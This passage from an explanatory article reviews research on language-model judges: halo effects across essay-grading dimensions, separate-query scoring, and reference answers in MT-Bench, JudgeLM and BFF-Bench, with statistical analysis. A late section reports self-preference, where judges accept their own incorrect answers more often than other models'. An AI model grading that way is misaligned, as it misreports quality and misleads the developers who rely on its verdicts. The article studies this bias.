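This calculation uses the correct verdicts, so 0.52 is the reliability of a grader that never makes a mistake. Haiku's verdicts gave almost the same figure, 0.522 against 0.523, so a reliability of 0.52 doesn't show that Haiku is a mediocre grader.

The figure is low because the answers don't differ much in quality. Zhu simulated judges with Haiku's error rate and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 was 0.01 when all the answers were equally good, because the items had no real differences to measure, and 0.68 when the answers differed most.

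Zhu's criticism of Feuer and colleagues is mild. They used alpha to compare four judges on one benchmark, so differences in the answers can't explain differences between the judges. Alpha could still rank the judges' accuracy wrongly, because a judge that makes the same kind of mistake throughout an answer can have a higher alpha. The objection applies more strongly to the high alpha values. The sample runs from OPT-125M to GPT-4, and such a wide spread would raise alpha. Zhu doesn't discuss it, but by the same reasoning the spread would also raise the correlations between dimensions.

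Zhu's experiment used one judge and artificial answers, and the usable answers covered only 13 questions. The argument about what KR-20 measures doesn't depend on these details, because the formula doesn't separate the judge's behaviour from the quality of the answers. To learn about the judge, an evaluator must either have correct labels for at least some answers or vary something about the judge, such as the wording of its prompt.

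### Residual halo in essay grading

If good answers are good in several ways, measuring halo requires an estimate of how good each answer is. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint from August 2026, Sunkavalli tried to do this with student essays. The hypotheses and main analyses were fixed before the data were collected, so the results couldn't influence the choice of test.

Twelve judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, each scored 977 Brazilian essays three times. The essays were practice for ENEM, a national exam with five competencies, each marked from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The judges had to give all five marks in response to a single query, without explaining them first.

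Marks for different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. Strong writers tend to do well on everything, so much of this correlation probably reflects real ability. *Residual halo* is the correlation that remains after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality.

1. Fit a *many-facet Rasch model* to all the marks. It assumes that log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k. The left-hand side is the log odds that an essay gets mark *k* and not the mark just below. On the right, θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the competency, ρ an adjustment for the repeat run, and τ_k the difficulty of reaching mark *k*.
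2. Use the fitted model to predict the mark that each judge should give each essay on each competency.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual mark and divide by the spread that the model expects. The result is a standardised residual, which is positive if the judge was more generous than predicted.
4. For each judge, correlate the residuals of every pair of competencies across the essays. Five competencies make ten pairs, and the average of the ten correlations is the judge's residual halo.

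Here is a simplified case with two competencies, in which the model predicts the same mark for both:

| Essay | Predicted mark | Judge A: grammar, argument | Judge B: grammar, argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 160, 160 | 160, 160 |
| 2 | 80 | 40, 40 | 40, 120 |
| 3 | 160 | 200, 200 | 200, 120 |
| 4 | 120 | 80, 80 | 80, 80 |

Both judges' scores are always 40 points away from the prediction. When judge A scores grammar too high, it also scores argument too high, so its residuals have a correlation of 1. Judge B's error on grammar is unrelated to its error on argument, so the correlation is 0.

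Residual halo averaged 0.264 across the 12 judges and ranged from 0.15, for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, to 0.49, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The model has only one level of quality for each essay, so these values don't isolate leakage from one competency to another. If a judge rates an essay higher than the other judges do, with good reasons on every competency, it will have five positive residuals, and the statistic will count them as halo.

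Sunkavalli tested whether judges show more halo than trained people do. The Brazilian data had no suitable human marks, so the pre-registered comparison used two sets of English essays from the ASAP collection, each marked by two trained raters. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other, and 0.148 when pooled. The judges exceeded the pooled value by 0.116, just over the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. However, the judges and the raters had marked different essays, in different languages, against different rubrics.

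After an independent reviewer raised this problem, Sunkavalli had 11 judges mark the ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters and put everyone's marks into one model per set. The result reversed:

| Essays | Judges: range (median) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' halo on set 7 rose from almost nothing to more than any judge's, even though their marks were the same as before. The difference came from the estimate of how good the essays were, which was originally based on human marks alone but now used marks from 11 judges and two people. If a human rater disagrees with the judges about an essay's overall merit, the new estimate will be closer to the judges' view, and the human rater's residuals will all have the same sign. That may be why the human values rose.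 If so, the reversal is no easier to interpret than the original result.

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and admits that the extra check might never have happened if the first comparison had failed. So the 0.264 shows that the judges' marks share something beyond the model's estimate of essay quality, but it doesn't establish that language models are worse than people at keeping dimensions separate.

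### One dimension at a time

Researchers have documented the halo effect in human raters since Thorndike's work in 1920, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite Hu and colleagues (2024) among the early studies of related confusions in language model judges. The traditional remedy is to score each dimension separately. This requires human raters to reread every answer, but a language model can score each dimension in a new query that doesn't include its earlier scores.

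Sunkavalli tested this on 125 of the Brazilian essays with six of the cheaper judges, using five queries per essay instead of one. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The experiment was small and not part of the registered plan, but it's easier to trust than the comparison with human raters because the same judges marked the same essays in both conditions. The result supports Wu and Aji's finding that grammar affected accuracy scores more when a single query covered all three dimensions.

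Feuer and colleagues ran a similar check on Arena-Hard-Auto in 2025. They had the judge score correctness, conciseness and style in separate prompts, and found that the models' ratings changed dramatically while their order stayed largely the same. They concluded that scoring everything together had not caused the failures they found. A stable order is weak evidence for this, because a judge would rank GPT-4 above OPT-125M under almost any prompt, whether or not it confused the dimensions. A more direct test would compare the correlations between dimensions when they are scored together and when they are scored separately.

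Neither study shows whether grading one dimension at a time makes the scores more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch measured this in September 2026 on 1,021 essays, chatbot replies and other texts from seven benchmarks with human labels. They asked three inexpensive current judges for 5,003 verdicts, first with a separate query for each dimension or criterion and then with one query per text. Even with one query per text, the judge returned a separate verdict on each dimension or criterion.

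| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that differed between the two arrangements | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that changed when the same single query was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Effect of separate queries on accuracy, in points | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| The same, leaving out the ELLIPSE essays | +0.5 | +0.7 | −1.2 |
| Cost of separate queries | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
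| Cost of single queries | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |

Separate queries changed many verdicts, and more than random variation would, judging by repeat runs on about a tenth of the texts. But they didn't make the judges consistently more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two arrangements for each judge on nine sets of texts, and only four of the 27 comparisons showed a clear difference in accuracy. Separate queries raised Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to readers' questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on HelpSteer2. They lowered both judges' accuracy by about 6 points on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English. Only the ELLIPSE differences remained significant after the main test was corrected for the number of comparisons.

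ELLIPSE is an odd case because the judges were harsh. With separate queries, Luna's marks averaged 1.28 levels below the human ones and matched them only 14% of the time. With a single query, the gap narrowed to 1.05 levels. Luna's accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax and from 12% to 26% on vocabulary, but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. A shared impression might have pulled the marks towards one another, making some more accurate and others less. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't measure halo, so this is only a guess.

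Still, it suggests one reason why reducing halo may not raise accuracy. When human labels for different dimensions are closely related, a judge's general impression of an answer predicts all of them well. In HelpSteer2, for example, the human ratings hardly separate correctness from helpfulness, so a judge could ignore the difference and lose little accuracy. Separate queries should help most with answers whose qualities conflict, such as a polished answer with a false claim. Wu and Aji built such answers deliberately, but ordinary test sets may contain few of them.

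Separate grading needed 4.9 times as many queries but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because the judge has to write a verdict and an explanation for each item either way, and that output accounts for most of the cost. Two of the providers also charged less for the instructions repeated in every query. The cost difference tends to grow with the number of items. For Gemini, separate queries cost 1.3 times as much on a set with two criteria per text and 2.5 times as much on one with ten.

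Asking for separate scores can also change how generous the judge is. Sunkavalli had 11 judges give some of the Brazilian essays one mark out of 1,000 instead of five marks out of 200 each. The effect on severity varied by judge, from 0.79 of a standard deviation of the human marks in one direction to 0.41 in the other. An evaluator who switches from one score to several should therefore not compare the new totals with the old.

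### When the scores and the verdict disagree

A developer who can't reproduce a judge's verdict from its scores can ignore the verdict and combine the scores by a fixed rule, such as ranking answers by correctness first. This removes the judge's unstated weighting of the criteria, but any halo effect in the scores remains.

A fixed pass mark is riskier than a ranking. On the 1,000-point Brazilian scale, the average marks of Sunkavalli's most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, and replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the marks by 133 points. A correctness score of 7 out of 10 may mean something quite different after the judge is updated. Comparing scores from one version of one judge avoids this problem.

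Disagreements also help identify answers to check by hand. If a judge prefers the answer it scored lower on correctness, it may have given an error too little weight. The preference may also be justified, for instance if the question asked for a poem and the mistake was trivial. A person can read those cases and decide, which takes much less time than reading every answer.

When people have labelled a sample of answers, separate scores can show which criteria a judge applies poorly. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes the grading software that Rao and Callison-Burch used, reports a test in which Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the cases of brevity but only 14% of the cases of verbosity. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. In Zhu's experiment, five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 mistakes, so a developer can see which items to rewrite.

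Without such labels, a missed error can't be detected from the scores. One of Zhu's answers explained how a refrigerator works without mentioning an expansion valve. Haiku still ticked the item about the valve, and that tick looked the same as its correct ones.

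## Reference answers for mathematics questions in MT-Bench

The 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues brought reference answers into common use, mainly for mathematics and reasoning questions. The reference answers were a remedy for grading failures like the one on the puzzle about oranges and bananas. GPT-4 failed in the same way on simple arithmetic.

### A bill for $280

In one of their examples, Benjamin buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The total is

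5 × 20 + 3 × 30 + 2 × 45 = 100 + 90 + 90 = 280

One candidate answered $115 and the other $295. With the default prompt, GPT-4 said $295 was correct before it wrote out a calculation. It got all three subtotals right but added them up to $295. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 the question without the candidates' answers, it correctly answered $280.

A language model writes its output in order, and each new word depends on everything before it. GPT-4 had already endorsed the figure of $295 in the candidate's answer by the time it added the subtotals. It therefore missed the error even though it had the knowledge to catch it.

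### Solving the problem before grading

Zheng and colleagues tried two other prompts. In the *reasoning-first* prompt, which they call chain-of-thought, they tell the judge to solve the problem step by step, compare both candidates' answers with its own solution, and then give a verdict. The candidates' answers are still in the prompt while the judge calculates.

Seeing a wrong answer can lead GPT-4 to miscalculate, even when it is prompted to reason first. Another question is how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The solutions are the 19 integers from −14 to 4. One candidate gave the correct number in a single sentence. The other worked through two cases, found the right range and miscounted it as 20. GPT-4, prompted to reason first, reproduced the second candidate's working almost word for word, including the 20, and marked the correct answer wrong. When asked the question separately,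 it counted ten integers in one case and nine in the other and got 19.

With the *reference-guided* prompt, GPT-4 first solves the problem in a separate query that doesn't contain the candidates' answers. The judge's prompt then includes this solution as the reference answer and instructs the judge to begin by comparing both candidates' answers with it. In the bookstore example, the judge would be given $280 and would only have to notice that neither $115 nor $295 matches.

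This is a *self-written reference*, the judge's own answer to the question, written before grading. It only keeps the candidates' mistakes out of the judge's calculation, without giving the judge any new facts.

### Three failures in 20

To compare the prompts, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the answers of two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments per prompt. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

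| Prompt | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| Reasoning first | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15–52% |
| Reference-guided | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5–36% |

The paper gives the counts but no intervals. The table shows Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of the range of true failure rates that fit a count. They are calculated as if the 20 judgments were independent, but each pair of answers appears twice, so the real uncertainty is larger. In a separate test, GPT-4's verdicts on mathematics questions stayed the same 86% of the time when the answers swapped places, so the second judgment of a pair adds little information.

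The drop from 14 failures to 3 is probably real. If the two prompts were equally prone to failure, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time with 20 independent judgments. With ten, and about seven failures against one or two, it would arise between 2% and 7% of the time. The drop from 6 to 3 is much weaker evidence, because chance would produce a gap that large about 45% of the time even with 20 independent judgments. The inequality example is a good reason to think that a separate query helps, but the difference in counts is too small to confirm it.

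It is also unclear how much of the improvement over the default prompt comes from solving the problem first. The default prompt lists six qualities, while the other two prompts mention only correctness and helpfulness and tell the judge to identify and correct mistakes. That change of emphasis may explain some of the fall from 14 to 6. GPT-4 similarly did better in Wu and Aji's experiment when it was asked only about accuracy.

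A more serious limitation is that the test counts only the mistake of accepting a wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer would have had no failures. A bad reference is likely to make a judge reject correct answers, but the test gave GPT-4 few chances to do this because LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B were poor at mathematics. They won only 7.5% and 18% of their comparisons in that category of MT-Bench.

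### Fifteen faulty references out of 40

The method spread despite the thin evidence. MT-Bench gives the judge GPT-4's reference answers by default for its mathematics and reasoning questions. According to Tan and colleagues, Arena-Hard prompts the judge to write its own reference answer before it analyses the candidates. This is closer to the reasoning-first prompt than to the separate query, because the candidates can still influence the reference.

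In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) later checked the MT-Bench references by hand, prompted by a review from the company Inflection AI. The mathematics and reasoning categories contain 20 two-turn questions and so 40 reference answers. Fifteen (37.5%) were either incorrect or "inconsistent", with a right final answer but invalid reasoning. The paper doesn't report how many fell into each group.

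One of the incorrect references concerns the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 chose a suitable formula:

area = ½ |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

With the coordinates filled in, this is

½ |0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1)| = ½ |0 − 3 − 3| = 3

GPT-4 dropped a minus sign and wrote 3 − 3 instead of −3 − 3. It therefore calculated the triangle's area as zero and concluded that the three points lie on a straight line.

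The method assumes that GPT-4 gets the answer right when it works without seeing the candidate answers. The audit weakens this assumption, because GPT-4 wrote these references that way and more than a third of them contained errors.

Checking these references by hand takes little work, because there are only 40 and the benchmark uses each one to grade every model. Krumdick and colleagues rewrote the faulty references and used the corrected questions in their own experiments.

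### A better average with worse grades

References can improve a benchmark's grading on average even when many of them are wrong. Suppose a judge grades one answer to each of 40 questions, and 15 of the references are wrong. With invented numbers of correct verdicts:

| | 25 questions with a correct reference | 15 questions with a wrong reference | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without references | 15 | 9 | 24 (60%) |
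| With references | 24 | 3 | 27 (67.5%) |

The judge's accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points overall, while on the 15 questions with a wrong reference it falls from 60% to 20%. More generally, let w be the share of wrong references, g the gain in accuracy where the reference is right, and l the loss where it is wrong. Then

change in average accuracy = (1 − w)g − wl

When w is 0.375, the average improves if the loss is less than 1.67 times the gain. A developer who looks only at the average would then conclude that the references work and keep the wrong ones.

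Krumdick and colleagues found this pattern in a newer judge, GPT-4o, when it compared a correct answer with an incorrect one. References that GPT-4o wrote itself raised its agreement with human experts (kappa) from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the rest. Its overall performance still improved.

A wrong reference does more harm as the candidates improve. If the triangle's area is 3 but the reference gives 0, a judge that follows the reference will reject 3 and accept 0, though it should still reject 5. Wrong references therefore do little damage when the candidates are weak and usually wrong in ways of their own. They also favour any model that makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. GPT-4, which wrote the references, was also one of the models that MT-Bench ranked.

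If a model answered all 15 affected questions perfectly and the judge gave it 1 instead of 10 each time, its average over the 160 MT-Bench replies would fall by 15 × 9 / 160, or 0.84 points. The true loss would be smaller, because some of the faulty references have the right final answer and the judge may sometimes disregard a bad one. Still, GPT-4 (8.99) scored only 1.05 points higher than GPT-3.5 (7.94) in the original paper. Repeating the benchmark wouldn't remove the error, because each run would use the same faulty references.

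Comparison with human votes might not reveal errors in the reference answers. The people who judged MT-Bench answers could consult a reference solution for some questions, including those on mathematics and reasoning. If GPT-4 also wrote those solutions, an error could have misled the judge and the humans in the same way and increased their agreement.

### JudgeLM and training with references

Zheng and colleagues changed only the prompt. In the same year, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained judges to use reference answers, a method they call *reference support*. They trained Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on up to 100,000 questions, each with two candidate answers and GPT-4's scores and reasons. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers once with a reference answer and once without, and the two judgments usually differed.

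To find out what happens when the reference is missing, Zhu and colleagues trained small versions of the 7-billion-parameter judge on 3,500 examples and tested each version both ways. The figures are rates of agreement with GPT-4's verdicts:

| Training examples | Tested without references | Tested with references |
|---|---|---|
| Without references | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| With references | 75.7% | 80.2% |
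| A random mixture of both | 76.9% | 80.4% |

When the judge trained with references had to grade without them, its agreement fell by 4.5 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute such drops to *format bias*, meaning that a judge works well only with the kind of prompt it was trained on. But this judge still did almost exactly as well as the one trained and tested without references, so it seems to have lost only the benefit of the references. Format bias is easier to see in the opposite case, where giving references to the judge trained without them lowered its agreement by 2.8 points and made it favour the first answer more strongly. Training on a mixture of examples with and without references, which Zhu and colleagues call *reference drop*, solved both problems.

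Some judges without this training also did worse with a reference. For example, GPT-3.5's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 73.8% to 71.5%. The scores with and without references may not be fully comparable, because GPT-4 made separate judgments in each condition and the two columns may use different labels. Still, the results suggest that a judge must be able to use a reference before it can benefit from one.

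Among judges trained on the full data, larger ones benefited less from references, which added 3.0 points for the smallest judge, 1.1 for the middle one and 0.3 for the largest. On mathematics questions, the largest judge gained only 0.4 points. This doesn't contradict Zheng and colleagues, because JudgeLM scores judges on agreement with GPT-4's verdicts rather than with the correct answers, so a judge that copied one of GPT-4's mistakes would get credit for it.

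For the largest judge, the form of the reference mattered more than whether it had one. Zhu and colleagues inserted the reference answers into unrelated paragraphs, to imitate cases where nobody has prepared a tidy reference. The judge's agreement fell from 89.3% with the reference answers alone to 87.8% with 50-word paragraphs and 85.6% with 400-word ones. With no reference, its agreement was 89.0%.

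Zhu and colleagues also replaced references with different ones, and give an example in which the judge's preferences changed to match. They count this as an advantage because a developer can adapt the judge to a new purpose without retraining it. But a judge that follows any reference it receives will also follow a wrong one, such as a reference that gives a triangle an area of zero. A developer also can't rely on every judge to follow the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that scores become unreliable when the reference contradicts what the judge learned in training.

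## Expert-written references in finance: BFF-Bench

After finding many faulty references in MT-Bench, Krumdick and colleagues wanted to measure how much expert-checked references help a judge. They needed questions that language models often get wrong, so they built the Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark (BFF-Bench), which has 160 questions in 80 two-turn conversations.

Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote the questions and the reference answers by hand. Each question took about an hour. Analysts then checked every reference at least twice, and any correction went through the same checks.

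### A lease on telephones

One conversation is about IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. The first question is how the standard treats short or low-value leases. According to the reference, a company can spread the payments as an expense over the lease, and telephones count as low-value items.

In the second question, Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. The question asks how the lease affects her accounts for the year ending 31 December 2023. The reference works it out as follows:

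annual expense = (3,000 + 9,000 + 9,000) / 2 = $10,500

expense for nine months = 10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875

expense not yet paid = 7,875 − 3,000 = $4,875

A candidate answer that records only the $3,000 Abigail paid in 2023 would seem sensible without knowledge of the rule, but a judge with the reference can mark it wrong just by comparing $3,000 with the reference figure of $7,875.

### Marking 1,200 answers

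Six models answered the BFF-Bench questions and the 40 corrected MT-Bench questions, which gave 960 answers on finance and 240 on mathematics and reasoning. The models ranged from the very small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o. On the finance questions, people accepted 68% of GPT-4o's answers and 35% of Gemma's. For the other four models, the share was between 36% and 52%.

Three annotators, who could see the expert reference, marked each answer "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not sure". They marked an answer incorrect if any part of it was wrong or if it reached the right figure through a faulty step, although they allowed for rounding. If an answer only left something out, they had to decide whether the omission was crucial.

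Krumdick and colleagues dropped 164 answers (14%) because the annotators reached no consensus or agreed only that they weren't sure. Finance was harder to mark than mathematics. They dropped 16% of the finance answers and 5% of the others. More than a third of the answers they kept had one dissenting vote, so even a perfect judge might not agree with every label.

The remaining 1,036 answers form the test for single grading, in which the judge rules one answer correct or incorrect. For pairwise grading, Krumdick and colleagues made 604 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. They released the labelled answers as VERDICTS.

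The judge's prompt covered only correctness and gave no instruction to weigh errors against good style or extra detail. Most of the grading mistakes in this experiment therefore probably came from missing errors in the answers rather than discounting them.

### What the judges had to compare with

All the models except Gemma also served as judges. They could reason before giving a verdict, and the final verdict was the majority of five attempts. Krumdick and colleagues varied the reference in the prompt:

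- *None*: the judge saw only the question and the candidate answer or answers.
- *Self-written*: the judge's own answer to the question.
- *Expert-written*: the BFF-Bench reference or the corrected MT-Bench one.
- *Wrong*: an answer to the right question with errors in it. One swapped the descriptions of annuities and IRAs, which are American retirement accounts.
- *Random*: a text unrelated to the question.

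Whenever there was a reference, the prompt told the judge that it "is always correct", even when it wasn't.

### Judges grade badly what they cannot answer

Because the judges had also been candidates, Krumdick and colleagues knew which questions each judge had answered correctly. They split the results accordingly. These are the kappas for pairwise grading:

| Judge | Answered correctly: none | Self-written | Expert | Answered incorrectly: none | Self-written | Expert |
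|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If the correct answer comes first in half the pairs, chance agreement is 50%, and the kappas can be converted to the share of pairs judged correctly. With its own reference, GPT-4o picked the correct answer in about 93% of pairs on questions it could answer (kappa 0.86) and about 58% on questions it couldn't (kappa 0.16). Expert references raised its accuracy on the questions it couldn't answer to about 92%.

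GPT-4o's kappas were low on the questions it got wrong mostly because it didn't know the answers. Those questions are probably harder in general, so they might also be harder to grade, regardless of what GPT-4o knows. The expert references make this explanation less likely, because with the right answer in the prompt, GPT-4o graded the same pairs almost as well as the easier ones.

On questions the judges could not answer, references they had written themselves lowered kappa for four of the five judges and left Phi-4's unchanged. The drops for Llama and Qwen are well within the margins of error, and even GPT-4o's two intervals overlap slightly. In single grading, two judges did better and three did slightly worse. These results are therefore stronger evidence that self-written references fail to help on such questions than that they do harm.

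A developer who uses self-written references normally can't see this split, because identifying the questions the judge got wrong requires correct answers. A developer who had those answers could give them to the judge instead.

Another option is to accept the judge's weak verdicts and correct for them with a small number of human labels. *Debiasing* methods estimate the judge's typical errors from a labelled sample and adjust its results on the unlabelled answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would take 1,000 labels without a judge would still take at least 500 with one.

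### When the judge already knows the answer

Expert references also helped on questions the judge had answered correctly, where GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.92 in pairwise grading and from 0.46 to 0.59 in single grading.

Part of the reason is the same as in the bookstore problem, which GPT-4 could solve by itself but got wrong after reading the candidates' answers. A reference written by the judge itself protects against that, and it raised GPT-4o from 0.78 to 0.86, more than halfway to the expert result. A judge that solves a problem once may also fail on another attempt, whereas the expert reference is the same every time.

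The expert reference also shows which convention the annotators used. One BFF-Bench question describes a set of asset-backed securities worth $550.75 million and asks for the loan-to-value ratio of Class A, which is worth $183.16 million. Dividing the Class A amount by the total gives 33.26%. The expert reference first subtracts from the total the $20.35 million that the sponsor must keep, and gets 34.53%. The question mentions the retained portion but includes no instruction to subtract it. Without the reference, a competent judge could settle on 33.26% and reject the answer that the annotators were told to accept.

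In single grading with expert references, GPT-4o's kappa was surprisingly lower on questions it had answered correctly (0.59) than on those it had not (0.81). Kappa depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers, which probably differs between the two groups of questions, so it is safer to compare references within a group. Pairwise grading avoids this problem because every pair contains one correct answer and one incorrect one.

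### The cost of a wrong reference

To find out whether it matters who wrote the reference, Krumdick and colleagues collected GPT-4o answers that people had marked correct and used those as references. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together had these kappas:

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Expert-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by people | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
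| Wrong | 0.21 |

The checked GPT-4o references provided about two-thirds of the gain from expert ones. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that correctness matters more than human authorship, and that checking a model's answers is a sufficient substitute for writing references by hand. But checking is enough only when the model's answer is correct. Somebody would still have to write or repair references for the roughly 32% of finance questions on which GPT-4o fell short, and those references are the most important ones for a judge like GPT-4o.

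A wrong reference cost 0.25 of kappa, while a checked GPT-4o reference gained 0.15. With the earlier formula for the change in average accuracy, the gain and the loss cancel out when the share of wrong references is

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.25) = 37.5%

This happens to be the share of faulty references in MT-Bench. It is only a rough guide, because kappas from different questions don't average exactly and Krumdick and colleagues made these references wrong on purpose. A model's natural mistakes may harm grading more or less than deliberate ones.

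With a wrong reference, the judges accepted few incorrect answers but rejected many correct ones. A random reference did not have this effect. Presumably, judges ignore a text about something else but treat a slightly wrong answer to the right question as correct.

The kappa of 0.21 may understate the harm a wrong reference can do. A judge that followed a wrong reference perfectly would reject almost every answer and have a kappa of about zero, so these judges scored higher only because they sometimes failed to follow it. GPT-4o occasionally overruled a wrong reference, as it did with the swapped retirement products, but most of the failures were reasoning errors, such as claiming that the answer and the reference agreed when they didn't. A judge that is better at comparing texts could therefore have a lower kappa when the reference is wrong, unless it is also better at recognising the mistake.

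### A small judge with the right answers

Qwen 2.5 7B is a small open model that got more than half the finance questions wrong. With expert references, it outdid GPT-4o without them in one of the two formats:

| Judge and reference | Single grading (kappa) | Pairwise grading (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, self-written | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, expert | 0.68 | 0.95 |
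| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, self-written | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, expert | 0.63 | 0.85 |

F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1 and does not subtract chance agreement. In single grading, Qwen with expert references (0.63) was clearly ahead of GPT-4o with no reference (0.47) or with its own (0.52). A second set of prompts, written from scratch, gave nearly the same result. In pairwise grading, Qwen was only slightly ahead of GPT-4o with no reference and slightly behind GPT-4o with its own. Choosing between two answers may be easier without a reference because the judge can look for where they differ.

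The most capable candidate was not always the best judge. Llama 3.3 70B answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly, but with expert references its kappa in single grading was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o.

Even with a good reference, grading requires a capable judge. Krumdick and colleagues also tried picking whichever answer in a pair was more similar to the expert reference. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, had a kappa of 0.15. The best *embedding model*, which compares texts by representing the meaning of each as a list of numbers, reached 0.35. With the same references, Qwen reached 0.63 on the questions it could not answer itself and 0.78 on the rest. Two answers about a lease may differ in only one figure, which barely changes their overall similarity to the reference.

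They also tested *reward models*, which are trained to score answers and need no reference. The best of five had a kappa of 0.44 on the pairs, so this training did not make up for the missing references.

### Judges grading their own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. To look for it in single grading, Krumdick and colleagues measured how often a judge accepts an incorrect answer and how often it rejects a correct one. On average, judges accepted their own incorrect answers more often than other models', whatever reference they had. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference or one it had written itself. Expert references reduced both kinds of error and narrowed the gap.

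However, some of this gap would appear even if judges had no preference for their own work. A judge's own incorrect answers all come from questions it got wrong, while other models' incorrect answers also come from questions the judge can answer. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of incorrect answers on questions it can't answer and 10% on questions it can, no matter who wrote them. It will accept 60% of its own incorrect answers, but only 35% of other models' incorrect answers if half of them are on questions it can answer. The error rates that Krumdick and colleagues report pool all the questions, so they don't distinguish this effect from favouritism. Comparing how often a judge accepts its own and other models' incorrect answers to the same questions would separate the two.

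The warning about self-written references holds under either explanation. A judge that checks its own incorrect answer against a reference with the same mistake will find that they agree. Krumdick and colleagues add that a model's own references can increase self-preference even as overall agreement improves. This matters most when the judge is also ranked on the leaderboard.

### The annotators had the same references

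When a judge was given an expert reference, it had the same text that the annotators saw on their screens. The annotators had instructions to report any error they found in the reference but to grade "as if the reference is correct". The high kappas with expert references therefore measure how well the judge and annotators agree when both compare an answer with the same text. They are evidence about correctness only if the references are correct.

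The references are probably much better than MT-Bench's originals, but they contain small errors. In the loan-to-value conversation, the reference uses an appraised value slightly different from the one in the question and later gives 33.24% where the division comes to 33.26%. These errors are too small to matter under the rounding rule, and in Krumdick and colleagues' released labels all three annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer to the second question. A debatable convention is a bigger concern, because if annotators and judge both follow it, their agreement will be high whether or not other experts would accept the convention.

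A shared answer can produce close agreement even among people who don't know the subject. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, two of the authors graded GPT-4o's answers with access to the official answer and the relevant legal documents. They had no specialised legal training, yet their kappa was 0.88. A language model judge agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of answers, a kappa of about 0.74. In nearly all of the disagreements, the model rejected an answer that people accepted, often because the answer was consistent with the facts but less specific.

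The finance results give some idea of how much sharing the annotators' reference text matters. The checked GPT-4o references had been marked correct in the same way as good candidate answers, but the annotators did not grade with them. Kappa was 0.08 lower with these references than with the expert ones, and some of that difference may come from sharing the exact text. The checked references still raised kappa by 0.15 over no reference, but this gain is not entirely independent of the expert references, because a GPT-4o answer passed the check only if it agreed with the expert reference. To measure the effect properly, experts who had never seen the references would have to grade the same answers.

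Even so, the shared references can't easily explain the main result. Without a reference in the prompt, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it couldn't, even though the labels for both groups came from the same kind of annotation.

### Questions with more than one good answer

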